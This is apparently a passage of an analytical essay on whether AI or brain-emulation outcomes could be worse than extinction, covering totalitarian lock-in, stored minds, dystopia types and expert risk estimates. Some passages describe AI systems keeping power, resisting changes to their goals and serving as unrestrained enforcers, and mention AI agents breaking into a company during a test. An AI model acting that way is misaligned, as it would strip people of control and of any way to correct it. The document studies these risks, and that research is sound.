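In "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (2014), Peter Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively concluded that emulation would be safer if it arrived earlier. They argued that while computers are still slow, the first emulations will be few and expensive to run, so society will have time to adjust. If computers are already fast, whoever has the first scan could suddenly have an enormous workforce. Computers have become much faster since 2014, while emulation hasn't progressed beyond the fly, so by their argument the chance to develop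 it more safely is shrinking.

Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that uploading first doesn't replace the arrival of superintelligent AI, but adds another dangerous transition before it. Let a be the chance that AI leads to something worse than extinction if it comes first. Let u be the chance that the age of uploads does so, and b the chance that AI does so later, in a world that uploads have already changed. Uploading first is safer in this respect only if

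u + (1 − u) × b < a

With made-up values of 5% for a and 2% for u, b would have to be below about 3.1%. The uploads would need to cut the danger from AI by more than a third to offset the danger they had added. A thousand fast copies of a careful researcher might do enough safety work to achieve this, but copies of a careless one could spend their time on other work. Bostrom also feared that emulation research would teach engineers just enough about the brain to build an AI that used some of its methods but lacked human motives.

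Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities, so the claim that uploads are more likely to lead to an outcome worse than extinction remains unproven. The argument does support the weaker claim that human motives don't guarantee a better worst case.

It may not be possible to choose whether uploading or advanced AI comes first. By late 2026, AI systems could write most of a company's software, while emulation researchers still disagreed about whether a fly had been uploaded. Unless governments stop AI for decades, advanced AI will almost certainly come first and may be what makes uploading possible. The people most at risk of abuse as emulations would then live in a world that AI or its owners already control.

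### Protection before the first human upload

Sandberg's 2014 paper proposes a "principle of assuming the most," under which people assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If researchers wouldn't inflict a certain amount of pain on a mouse, they shouldn't inflict it on an emulated mouse either. Sandberg adds that software makes some kindnesses easier, since a programmer could give an emulated animal a perfect painkiller by switching off part of the model. The principle is cautious and easy to follow while emulations are rare, but it will be harder to follow when companies can make a lot of money by assuming the opposite.

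Eckersley and Sandberg put more weight on computer security. If emulated people can reliably own and defend the machines they run on, they could live on hardware that nobody else can read or copy. If computers are always easy to break into, any emulation is at risk of theft, and publishing the technology openly becomes more dangerous. In 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, which gives little reason for optimism about keeping such machines secure.

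The brain emulation group Carboncopies responded to the fly affair by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Such tests could protect customers from companies that sell an imitation as survival, at least where behaviour would reveal the difference, but they can't show whether anyone is conscious.

Another proposal would give each original human one vote and one share of moral weight, divided among all their copies. This would stop a rich candidate from winning an election by copying himself a million times. But it would also mean that each of the thousand copies in the stress test counted for a thousandth of a person, and the more copies a torturer made, the less each would matter. It seems better to divide votes among copies but give each copy full protection from cruelty.

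No country appears to have a law written for emulated people. Existing laws fit them badly because human rights belong to human beings and animal welfare laws cover living animals. Idaho and Utah have barred artificial intelligence from legal personhood. No court has decided whether an emulation counts as artificial intelligence, but its owner would have a strong incentive to argue that it does.

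Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. European data protection rules would treat a scan of a living person's brain as personal data, but they don't apply to the dead. A destructive scan kills the patient or starts with someone who has already died, so they would no longer protect the data by the time it could become a person.

Public support for protecting digital minds may come slowly. In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, experts predicted that within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would want them to have basic protection against harm, and about a third would want them to have civil rights. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten thousand years in that decade.

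## Why a bad outcome could last

Extinction is permanent, whereas Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China all fell or softened within a human lifetime. If the harm from a successful project lasted only as long as those regimes did, later generations might do well, and it would be hard to argue that extinction was better. Success is more plausibly worse than extinction if it leads to lock-in, a state of the world that those living in it can no longer change.

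### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived. These governments try to remake human nature and control almost every part of life. Ordinary dictatorships, which have narrower aims, have often lasted a long time.

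Caplan found little evidence that totalitarian governments were doomed. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and he thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Misery alone doesn't seem to bring down such a government. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

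The Soviet and Chinese communist regimes were vulnerable when power passed to a new leader. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and they ended the Soviet Union. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided this by considering only hardliners for leader.

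Caplan attributes these changes of direction mainly to the existence of freer countries nearby. Senior officials saw that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have neither problem, since its officials would have no other country to compare it with and it would have no rival to keep up with.

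Caplan also considered which technologies would make a regime last longer. He expected little from better surveillance, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing just a few thousand dissidents a year. Brain scans or genetic screening might identify a sceptic who is quietly rising through the party, which cameras can't do. Life extension would do more, because it would postpone the succession indefinitely. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat while they lived, so he thought that with good enough medicine they would still be in power.

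### What AI could change

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to build institutions that preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument is about feasibility and gives little indication of whether people would want to build such institutions.

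For a bad outcome to last, the founder's values must first survive. Laws and scriptures are too short to cover every future case, so later generations reinterpret them. A computer could instead store a whole mind, either an AI or an emulation of the founder, and the institution could ask it to rule on new cases.

Digital error correction would keep the stored mind from decaying. Suppose each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a given year. If a computer keeps three copies and resets each bit to the majority value once a year, an error gets through only when two copies of the same bit flip in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, three would have to flip, and the chance falls to about one in 10^17. A few more copies would protect even a very large file for millions of years. Storing the copies in different places would protect the file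 from fires and earthquakes.

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Human officials grow old and have goals of their own. AI systems could take over every job in the institution, including those of its soldiers and police. If one began to drift from its original goals, the institution could replace it with a fresh copy.

AI enforcers could also watch everyone all the time, and this may matter more than Caplan expected. He doubted that surveillance would help a regime much, because he thought the main danger came from hidden sceptics among its own officials, such as Gorbachev. A regime that runs on AI needs few human officials, and it can test copies of its AI officials with thousands of staged temptations, which is impossible with humans.

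Finally, Finnveden and colleagues suppose that the institution starts with the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. No outside rival would then be strong enough to defeat it.

Together these changes affect each of the main ways in which past regimes have ended.

| Way out | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Mao, 1976 | A stored mind that rules as he would have, or medicine that stops ageing |
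| People revolt | East Germany, 1989 | Constant surveillance, and police who never refuse an order |
| Soldiers or officials change sides | Romania, 1989 | AI enforcers that the regime can test and reset |
| An enemy wins a war | Nazi Germany, 1945 | No outside rival |
| Leaders reform the system | The Soviet Union under Gorbachev | Goals that no successor can rewrite, and no freer country to envy |

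Reform may be the hardest to rule out. A ruler who lives forever can still change his mind, get bored, or regret what he has done. He can prevent this only by binding his future self to his present wishes, and many rulers might not want to give up that much control. An AI that rules for itself might not be reluctant to do this, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve its current ones.

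### Doubts about a million-year regime

No human institution has lasted more than a few thousand years, so nobody has direct evidence about what could last a million. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he treats lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

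Software that rules could keep its original character for much longer than a human dynasty, because it can copy itself without any variation. Dictators may want their families to rule forever, but children differ from their parents and marry people the founder wouldn't have chosen, so a dynasty usually loses its original character within a few generations.

A better objection is that error correction protects a file but doesn't settle how to apply it. If a perfect copy of a medieval king's mind had to rule on patents for gene editing, it would first need years of education, and the education would change it. Two copies with different teachers might reach opposite verdicts, and the stored original wouldn't show which was right. The institution could avoid this by banning anything new, as Caplan expects a world government might, but it would then be poorly prepared for a new kind of disaster.

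Identical enforcers would also share the same weaknesses. Human soldiers differ, so a bribe or an argument that works on one may fail on the next. If a hacker found a way to turn one AI guard against the regime, the same method might turn all of them. A careful regime would use several designs and have them check one another, though this would give them more ways to disagree.

This also assumes that someone has solved alignment well enough for AIs to stay loyal for a million years, even in situations their makers never imagined. Today's methods are nowhere near that reliable. But if the AIs stop being loyal, the people under the regime aren't necessarily free, because the AIs might keep power and use it for their own goals.

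More basically, Caplan doubted that anyone could get that far. Bostrom had suggested in "What is a Singleton?" (2006) that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly, and he expected a world government to begin democratically or not at all. The obvious reply is Davidson's worry that a company could automate its own research and pull away from its rivals, though neither writer can point to a case that settles the question.

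These objections make perfect stability look doubtful, but they don't show that a regime would be short-lived. A regime that had to repair itself every few centuries could still last many thousands of years.

Caplan put a number on his own worry. He guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also gave figures for particular circumstances:

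| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

One of his two figures about countries is 250 times the other, so on his view nearly all the danger comes from political unification. The figures also imply that he put the chance of a world government at no more than about 20%, because a quarter of any higher number would exceed his overall estimate of 5%. He concluded that a world government set up to prevent other catastrophes could cause this one, which is also an objection to Goertzel's AI nanny.

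Caplan admitted that his numbers are guesswork. They date from 2008, and none is conditional on advanced AI. Anyone persuaded by *AGI and lock-in* would probably raise their estimate of the chance that a totalitarian world government, if one arose, would last a thousand years. That alone wouldn't be a reason to think such a government more likely to arise.

### How the chance of escape determines the duration

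A little arithmetic helps to show how stable a regime has to be before it counts as a long one. Let r be the chance in any year that people escape from it, and let T be the average number of years it lasts. The regime lasts through the current year, and with probability 1 − r it then faces the same prospects again, so

T = 1 + (1 − r) × T

which gives T = 1/r.

| Chance of escape each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
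|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 years | 99.9% |

For comparison, the Soviet Union lasted 74 years, Nazi Germany 12, and Mao's rule 27. That is three endings in 113 years, or about 2.7% a year. North Korea's regime, which has survived for 78 years, should also be counted, and it lowers the rate to about 1.6%. Four regimes are far too few for a reliable estimate. But if the true rate was close to this, a regime that lasted 10,000 years on average would have to be more than 100 times less likely to end in any given year.

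To last 10,000 years on average, a regime would have to close all five exits in the earlier table almost completely, including reform. Suppose each exit gives people a 0.4% chance of escape every year. The total chance is then about 2% a year, and the regime lasts 50 years on average. If AI closes four of the exits completely, the average rises only to 250 years.

But r may fall over time, because a regime that survives its first decades can use them to remove its weaknesses. If r starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the probability that nobody ever escapes is roughly 61%. If r stayed at 1%, the regime would be expected to last about a century. The early years would therefore be the best time to resist.

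Uncertainty about r also makes the average longer. Imagine a 90% chance that a new regime is of the ordinary kind, with r at 1%, and a 10% chance that it is of a very stable kind, with r at 0.01%. The expected duration is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 years

and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the less likely case. Someone who thinks that lock-in is improbable could still find that it accounts for most of the expected harm. This is also why the duration had such a large effect on the decision to launch superintelligence when future years counted in full.

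### The possibility of recovery

The strongest reply to the strong claim is that people might recover from a terrible outcome if they survive it. A terrible world that people can still leave has option value, the value of keeping a choice open, whereas extinction removes every later choice.

The same r shows how much this is worth. Let extinction be worth 0, and let each year of captivity be as bad as k ordinary years are good. Suppose that an escape leads to G good years for a population of the same size. Each further year of captivity then costs k and brings a chance r of gaining G, so captivity is better than extinction if

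r × G > k

A risk that the regime will eventually kill everyone doesn't change this condition, because extinction would end both the bad years and any chance of good ones.

If humanity could flourish for another million years after escaping, and k is 10, the condition holds whenever r is above one in 100,000. Even a regime that lasts 10,000 years on average would be better than extinction. So for anyone who counts future generations, the reply defeats the strong claim in most cases where the regime might some day fall.

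The case for preferring captivity to extinction is much weaker for someone who counts only people who are already alive. Even if medicine would give the captives 1,400 good years each after their release, the annual chance of escape, r, would have to be above 0.7% for captivity to be better. If they could expect only 40 good years, r would have to be above 25%. A regime with a 0.1% annual chance of escape would therefore be better than extinction for someone who also counts future people and worse for someone who doesn't, even if both agreed about how bad the captivity was and how long it would last.

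The sum also assumes that people who escape go on to something good. They might instead replace one tyranny with another, as revolutions have often done. If only half of escapes turn out well, r has to be twice as high. Someone who thinks no amount of later happiness can make up for severe suffering will reject the sum.

When r is zero, no finite G is large enough. The strong claim is therefore easiest to defend for a locked-in future in which life is worse than no life at all. Caplan limits his version in the same way. He wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", but did not suggest this about the regimes that ended.

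### Dystopias that people want

So far somebody has wanted to escape. The philosopher Toby Ord allows for worlds in which few people do. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, treats extinction as one way for humanity to lose its potential and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as another. His remaining category is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The EA Forum's reference page on dystopias gives his names for three kinds, which differ in how many of the people living there want the world to be that way:

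- **Undesired dystopia.** Nobody wants it, but nobody can leave it alone. Competition could produce one if everyone had to give up leisure, family and eventually most of what they valued to keep up with rivals who had already done so. Hanson's world of copied workers on subsistence wages might become an example if they came to hate it.
- **Enforced dystopia.** A few people want it and impose it on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Caplan's world government would be one.
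- **Desired dystopia.** Most people want it. Ord's examples include a world that never recognises some serious injustice, and one in which people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

How people could escape depends on the kind of dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, they have to defeat whoever enforces it. In an undesired one, which has no enforcer, they all have to stop competing at about the same time, because anyone who stops early loses. A desired dystopia needs no enforcement because hardly anyone is trying to get out, so all five exits in the earlier table could stay available forever without anyone using them.

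Ord's definition covers a wide range of worlds. A world with "little" value is still better than one with none, so many dystopias in his sense would be better than extinction, and a few might be more pleasant than the present. They count as catastrophes because humanity would have lost the chance of a much better future.

### Making present moral errors permanent

A desired dystopia might result from giving AI the values that most people hold now. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this kind of loss in his essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). He argues that survival is only half of the problem, and that humanity may have more room to make the future better than to make its own survival more likely.

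In one of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), he and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and the natural world has recovered. They then list ways in which such a world could still fall far short:

- It might treat digital minds as property, so that a small free population lived among a vast number of owned ones. It might also give them the vote and lose whatever is distinctive about human values, if that matters.
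- It might mistake what makes a life go well, and fill the galaxy with blissful minds that know and achieve nothing. If pleasure is all that counts, the mistake would be to fill it with anything else.
- It might let whoever arrives first claim the resources of other star systems, or leave nearly all of those resources unused.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by the gambles one should accept in its place. If a 50–50 gamble between a near-best future and early extinction is better than the certainty of some other future, the near-best future is more than twice as good as that other one. They conclude that many apparently wonderful futures are worth less than half as much as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. If so, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of one of these apparently wonderful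 futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this isn't intuitively obvious.

They argue in part that the value of the future may behave like a product of many factors, where one low score drags down the whole. A future that scored 90% on each of ten factors would have only about 35% of the possible value. But a product of positive numbers can't fall below zero, so this model, like Bostrom's model of when to launch, can't represent outcomes worse than extinction.

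A future can also fall short of the best without being bad. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow, since our own world without its cruelty and pain might be worth no more than that. Such a future would be a harmful success only if somebody in it was coerced, owned, altered or made to suffer. That would include a future where people keep digital minds as property, even if nobody else had cause to complain.

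The argument about present values is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on an exotic theory of value. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. If someone in 1800 had aligned a superintelligence with prevailing opinions and told it never to change, it might still be enforcing them.

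We have no reason to think our generation is the first to get everything right. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to farming, which gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives every year, and suggest that this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. People who disagree about animals usually see some other great error in the present, such as abortion, restrictions on migration, the destruction of nature or the loss of faith. These views can't all be correct, but if any of them is, an AI that kept the world as it is now would prolong a moral catastrophe.

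The forum essay *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values" as one of the routes to totalitarianism. People who aren't wicked could still bring this about if they were as mistaken about values as people usually are and confident enough to prevent later corrections.

An obvious precaution is to let an AI's goals change as people learn. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was meant to do this by looking ahead to what people would want if they knew more. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends a less ambitious target, which it calls viatopia. People would try to reach a condition from which society can steer itself towards a very good state, rather than choose a final state themselves. They would be trying to keep r high for any mistakes they hadn't noticed.

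A society that is free to correct its mistakes can also make new ones, and a future majority or a usurper might use that freedom to prevent further change. Preventing that permanently would require an institution that nobody could overrule. Its founders would have to be right about which changes to forbid, because their mistakes would be as hard to undo as a tyrant's.

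## How likely harmful successes are

A harmful success could last ten thousand years and still deserve little attention if it were extremely unlikely. Many people have published a probability of AI disaster, but few of their figures can be used to estimate how likely a harmful success is, because most cover either extinction alone or extinction combined with some of the outcomes in which people survive.

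### What researchers and the public have estimated

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the 2024 survey. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

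Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023.

A respondent who says 10% may expect a hostile AI to kill everyone, or to keep everyone alive and powerless. The figure also isn't an upper limit on the risk of a harmful success, because respondents may not count a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule the world. Nearly everyone would lose their power, but the human species wouldn't obviously be disempowered, since a human would be in charge.

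The respondents also disagree widely. A quarter of them put the probability at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. From this, Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers suggested that some of the optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates aren't a reason to leave it unregulated. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

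People who attend events about the danger give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly different question. Both groups chose to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

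An older type of question separates the outcomes a little better. It asks respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with extinction as the example of the worst. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median respondent in 2019 gave 10% to "on balance bad" and 2% to the worst category. In 2016 the figures were 10% and 5%. But respondents could put a permanent dystopia in either category, depending on how bad they think it would be.

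Some recent estimates are clearly for extinction alone. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Other news coverage blurs the distinction between extinction and losing control of AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on an "irreversible loss of control", which people could survive.

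Members of the public are worried too. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a similar result from a September 2026 poll. These polls measure how likely people think the outcomes are, not whether they would prefer extinction to a permanent dystopia.

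Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a study in which a majority of seriously ill hospital patients rated being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death. But the patients were judging their own lives, and someone who would rather die than live in captivity can still want humanity to survive.

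### Estimates of survival in a bad world

Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. They make this as a comparison and don't put a percentage on it in the argument's opening statement. How plausible it is depends on which of their three outcomes one has in mind:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population suffers so much that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
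- In a net suffering outcome, at some point more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true of everyone who will ever live.

A civilisation spread across many galaxies could meet the first condition even if nearly all its inhabitants were happy. The first outcome could therefore be fairly likely without supporting the strong claim. For someone who judges outcomes by adding up the value of lives, the strong claim depends on the third outcome, which is much harder to reach.

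Other writers have declined to give numbers. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, leaves open whether a rogue AI would lead to more expected suffering than other futures. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, treat "AI-Dystopia" and "Paperclipalypse" as separate worlds but don't assign probabilities to them.

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted futures into seven classes, using an empty universe as the zero point, and estimated their odds. The last column shows his estimates for a hypothetical future in which people never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere, converted from odds to rounded percentages.

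| Class | What it means | Probability without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
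| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Below 0.5% |

Soares was highly confident that a misaligned superintelligence would lead to "unconscious meh", a universe full of something worthless after everyone has died. He put the probability of strong dystopia below 0.5% in every scenario he considered. He warned that his numbers were rough and might change if he thought about them for a few more minutes.

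One commenter, surprised by this confidence, gave a misaligned superintelligence a 30% chance of leading to a weak dystopia, a 60% chance of "unconscious meh" and a 10% chance of "conscious meh". The commenter would have put weak dystopia at about 50% if they had ignored other people's opinions. Such a wide gap between two thoughtful people suggests that neither has much evidence.

Soares's classes don't exactly match the ones in this report. A tyranny in which life is slightly better than nothing would be "conscious meh", even though it would be far worse than a null failure. Soares also defined a misaligned AI as one that isn't aligned with what humanity would ideally want. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel owner fits this definition, but Soares's reasons for expecting a lifeless universe don't apply to it.

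### "Varieties of Doom"

The forum essay "Varieties of Doom" attempts a similar separation for a different purpose. Its author used to tell people privately that p(doom), the probability of an AI disaster, was 12%, but stopped because the number didn't correspond to any particular belief. The essay compares doom to an onion with seven layers. In the outermost layer, existential ennui, everyone survives, but machines are better company than people, and people feel inferior.

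The author objects that merging the layers can make a number seem to justify policies that don't follow from it. Someone in 1900 might have put the chance of disaster from the greenhouse effect at 20% without agreeing that governments should ban engines or keep them all in state facilities. Different disasters call for different precautions, and a single percentage doesn't show which disaster the speaker has in mind.

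The essay also estimates how much of value would survive if AI replaced humanity. It multiplies the probabilities that the successors would have each of six properties, including being conscious, caring about one another and getting bored. The product is about 46%, which the author lowers to a third because the list is incomplete. Multiplying the probabilities that each property is missing gives about a one in 2.5 million chance of a universe with none of them.

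Critics pointed out that multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the properties are independent. If all six depended on the same facts about training, the successors would be much more likely to have all of them or none. Critics also objected that value might require all six, so that losing one would be nearly as bad as losing them all. By the essay's figures, there is a more than 50% chance that the successors would have only some of the properties.

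If the author is right that the successors might be valuable, extinction could be worth more than zero. A harmful success would then compare less well with extinction, which would make the strong claim easier to defend.

### The narrow-target argument

The main reason for expecting harmful successes to be rare is that several conditions have to hold together:

1. The AI's goal must give it a use for living people, which most possible goals don't.
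2. It must also treat them badly enough for life to be worse than nothing. A goal that involved people could equally be met by happy ones.
3. To produce the worst possible world, it would need a reversed goal, as in SignFlip.

One forum participant dismissed the risk of literal hell as negligible because three things would all have to happen. The makers would have to align the AI extremely well, choose a design with no protection against a reversed sign, and then suffer the reversal. Using made-up numbers for illustration, if the first two each had a 10% chance and the third had a 1% chance, the chance of all three would be one in 10,000. The participant thought most s-risks would be weak dystopias.

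Experiences can be much better or much worse than anything unconscious, and Soares also thinks that conscious beings are far more likely to have goals that involve consciousness. He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced misaligned superintelligences would be conscious. If so, most of them would have no particular interest in whether anything feels pain.

The argument is persuasive if an AI's goal is something like a random draw, but less so if training or an owner selects the goal.

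### Why the target may be wider

As in Dai's clustering argument, developers who aim at human values are more likely to produce an AI whose goals involve people. The commenter who gave weak dystopia a 30% chance argued more specifically that training often rewards an AI for something like predicting humans, which is meaningful to people but isn't what they really want. Optimising hard for such a proxy tends to make it diverge from what people want. An AI with the goal of predicting people might keep a great many of them, in whatever condition made them easiest to predict.

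A human owner already has goals that involve other people, and some owners would want to dominate them. Such an owner would deliberately direct the AI toward that goal, so the AI wouldn't have to end up with such a specific goal by accident.

Researchers take this danger seriously. Portfolio reports that between 69% and 72% of the AI Impacts respondents considered it a substantial or extreme concern that authoritarian regimes would use AI to control their populations in the next thirty years. Only 46% felt the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. But these figures don't measure how likely either outcome is, because a person can be very worried about an outcome that is unlikely or temporary. Some of the respondents were also probably thinking of surveillance that already exists.

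*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to an estimate. It reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave the centralisation of power more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take practical precautions. But the threshold for a catastrophe was low, at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a dictatorship could cause either without being global or permanent.

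### Survival as evidence of alignment

A participant in a forum discussion used Bayes's theorem to argue that survivors of superintelligence should expect to be in a good world. If misaligned AIs nearly always kill everyone and aligned ones never do, the fact that people are still alive is strong evidence that the AI is aligned. Let a be the chance that the AI is aligned, and s the chance that people survive a misaligned one. Among the futures in which people survive, the share with a misaligned AI is

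(1 − a) × s / (a + (1 − a) × s)

The participant thought that s was very low but a wasn't, which makes the share small. An opponent described alignment as a tiny target surrounded by a region of near misses, where people survive but lose something important. On this view, a is very low but s isn't. The following numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance of alignment (a) | Chance of surviving misalignment (s) | Share of surviving futures with a misaligned AI | Overall chance of surviving under a misaligned AI |
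|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| 1% | 2% | 66% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 20% |

The Bayesian argument is sound, but it assumes people have already survived. Someone deciding whether to launch needs the overall risk of a harmful success, which is in the last column. That risk is almost the same in the first and third rows, even though the share of surviving futures with a misaligned AI is very different, because low odds of alignment mostly increase the chance of extinction.

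People disagree about the value of s. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, some participants argue that humans care at least slightly about weaker creatures, so an AI might too. Keeping Earth habitable would take almost none of a spacefaring AI's resources, so a little care could be enough to save everyone. By one participant's summary, Yudkowsky disagrees, giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind in this way and AI roughly 0%, because human kindness depended on too many accidents of evolution. It also matters why people survive. A high s might mean more people living tolerable lives if the AI spares them because it cares a little, but it means more captives if the AI keeps them because it needs them for its goal.

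Survival also gives no evidence about whom the AI is aligned with. Suppose that one in ten of the aligned AIs in the first row obeys someone who wants to rule cruelly. The survivors would be right to conclude that the AI was doing what its makers wanted, but these cases add 3 percentage points of risk, twice as much as the misaligned AIs.

### Whether tiny probabilities should count

An extremely bad outcome can dominate an expected-value calculation even when its probability is tiny, though Sotala and Gloor accept that there would be little reason to care about s-risks if they were exceedingly unlikely. Suppose that a weak dystopia has a 3% chance and is as bad as the best future is good, and that a strong dystopia has a one in 100,000 chance and is a million times worse than the weak one. If the best future is worth 1, the expected loss is 0.03 from the weak dystopia and 10 from the strong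 one. If the strong dystopia is only a thousand times worse, its expected loss falls to 0.01, and the weak one matters more. Nobody knows which multiplier is right, so the calculation gives very little guidance.

In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Bostrom showed how such reasoning can be exploited. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always increase the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that there is a mistake in this reasoning, but they disagree about what it is.

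One remedy is to ignore any probability below a certain threshold, such as one in a million. But people can divide a risk into pieces that each fall below the threshold. If a thousand projects each have a one in two million chance of creating a hell, the rule lets them all go ahead, although together they create a risk of about one in 2,000. The rule has to apply to the projects' combined risk, and it isn't obvious which risks to combine.

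Another remedy is to cap how bad any outcome can be. This blocks the mugger, but once the cap is reached, it no longer matters whether a million or a trillion more people are tortured.

Refusing to follow small probabilities also has the awkward consequence that a tiny reduction in probability must sometimes outweigh a thousandfold increase in harm. Most people would rather suffer a minor harm for certain than face a 99% chance of one a thousand times as bad. If they keep making the same choice while each step multiplies the harm by a thousand and cuts its probability by 1%, then after 2,000 steps they should accept the minor harm to avoid about a two-in-a-billion chance of a vastly greater one. To reject that conclusion, they have to reverse their choice at some step.

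A tiny estimate may also be less reliable than it looks. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that the argument behind such an estimate might be mistaken. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a strong dystopia at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original figure. This is a good reason to distrust claims that the risk is practically zero, but it doesn't make the higher figure trustworthy, because the 1% is also a guess.

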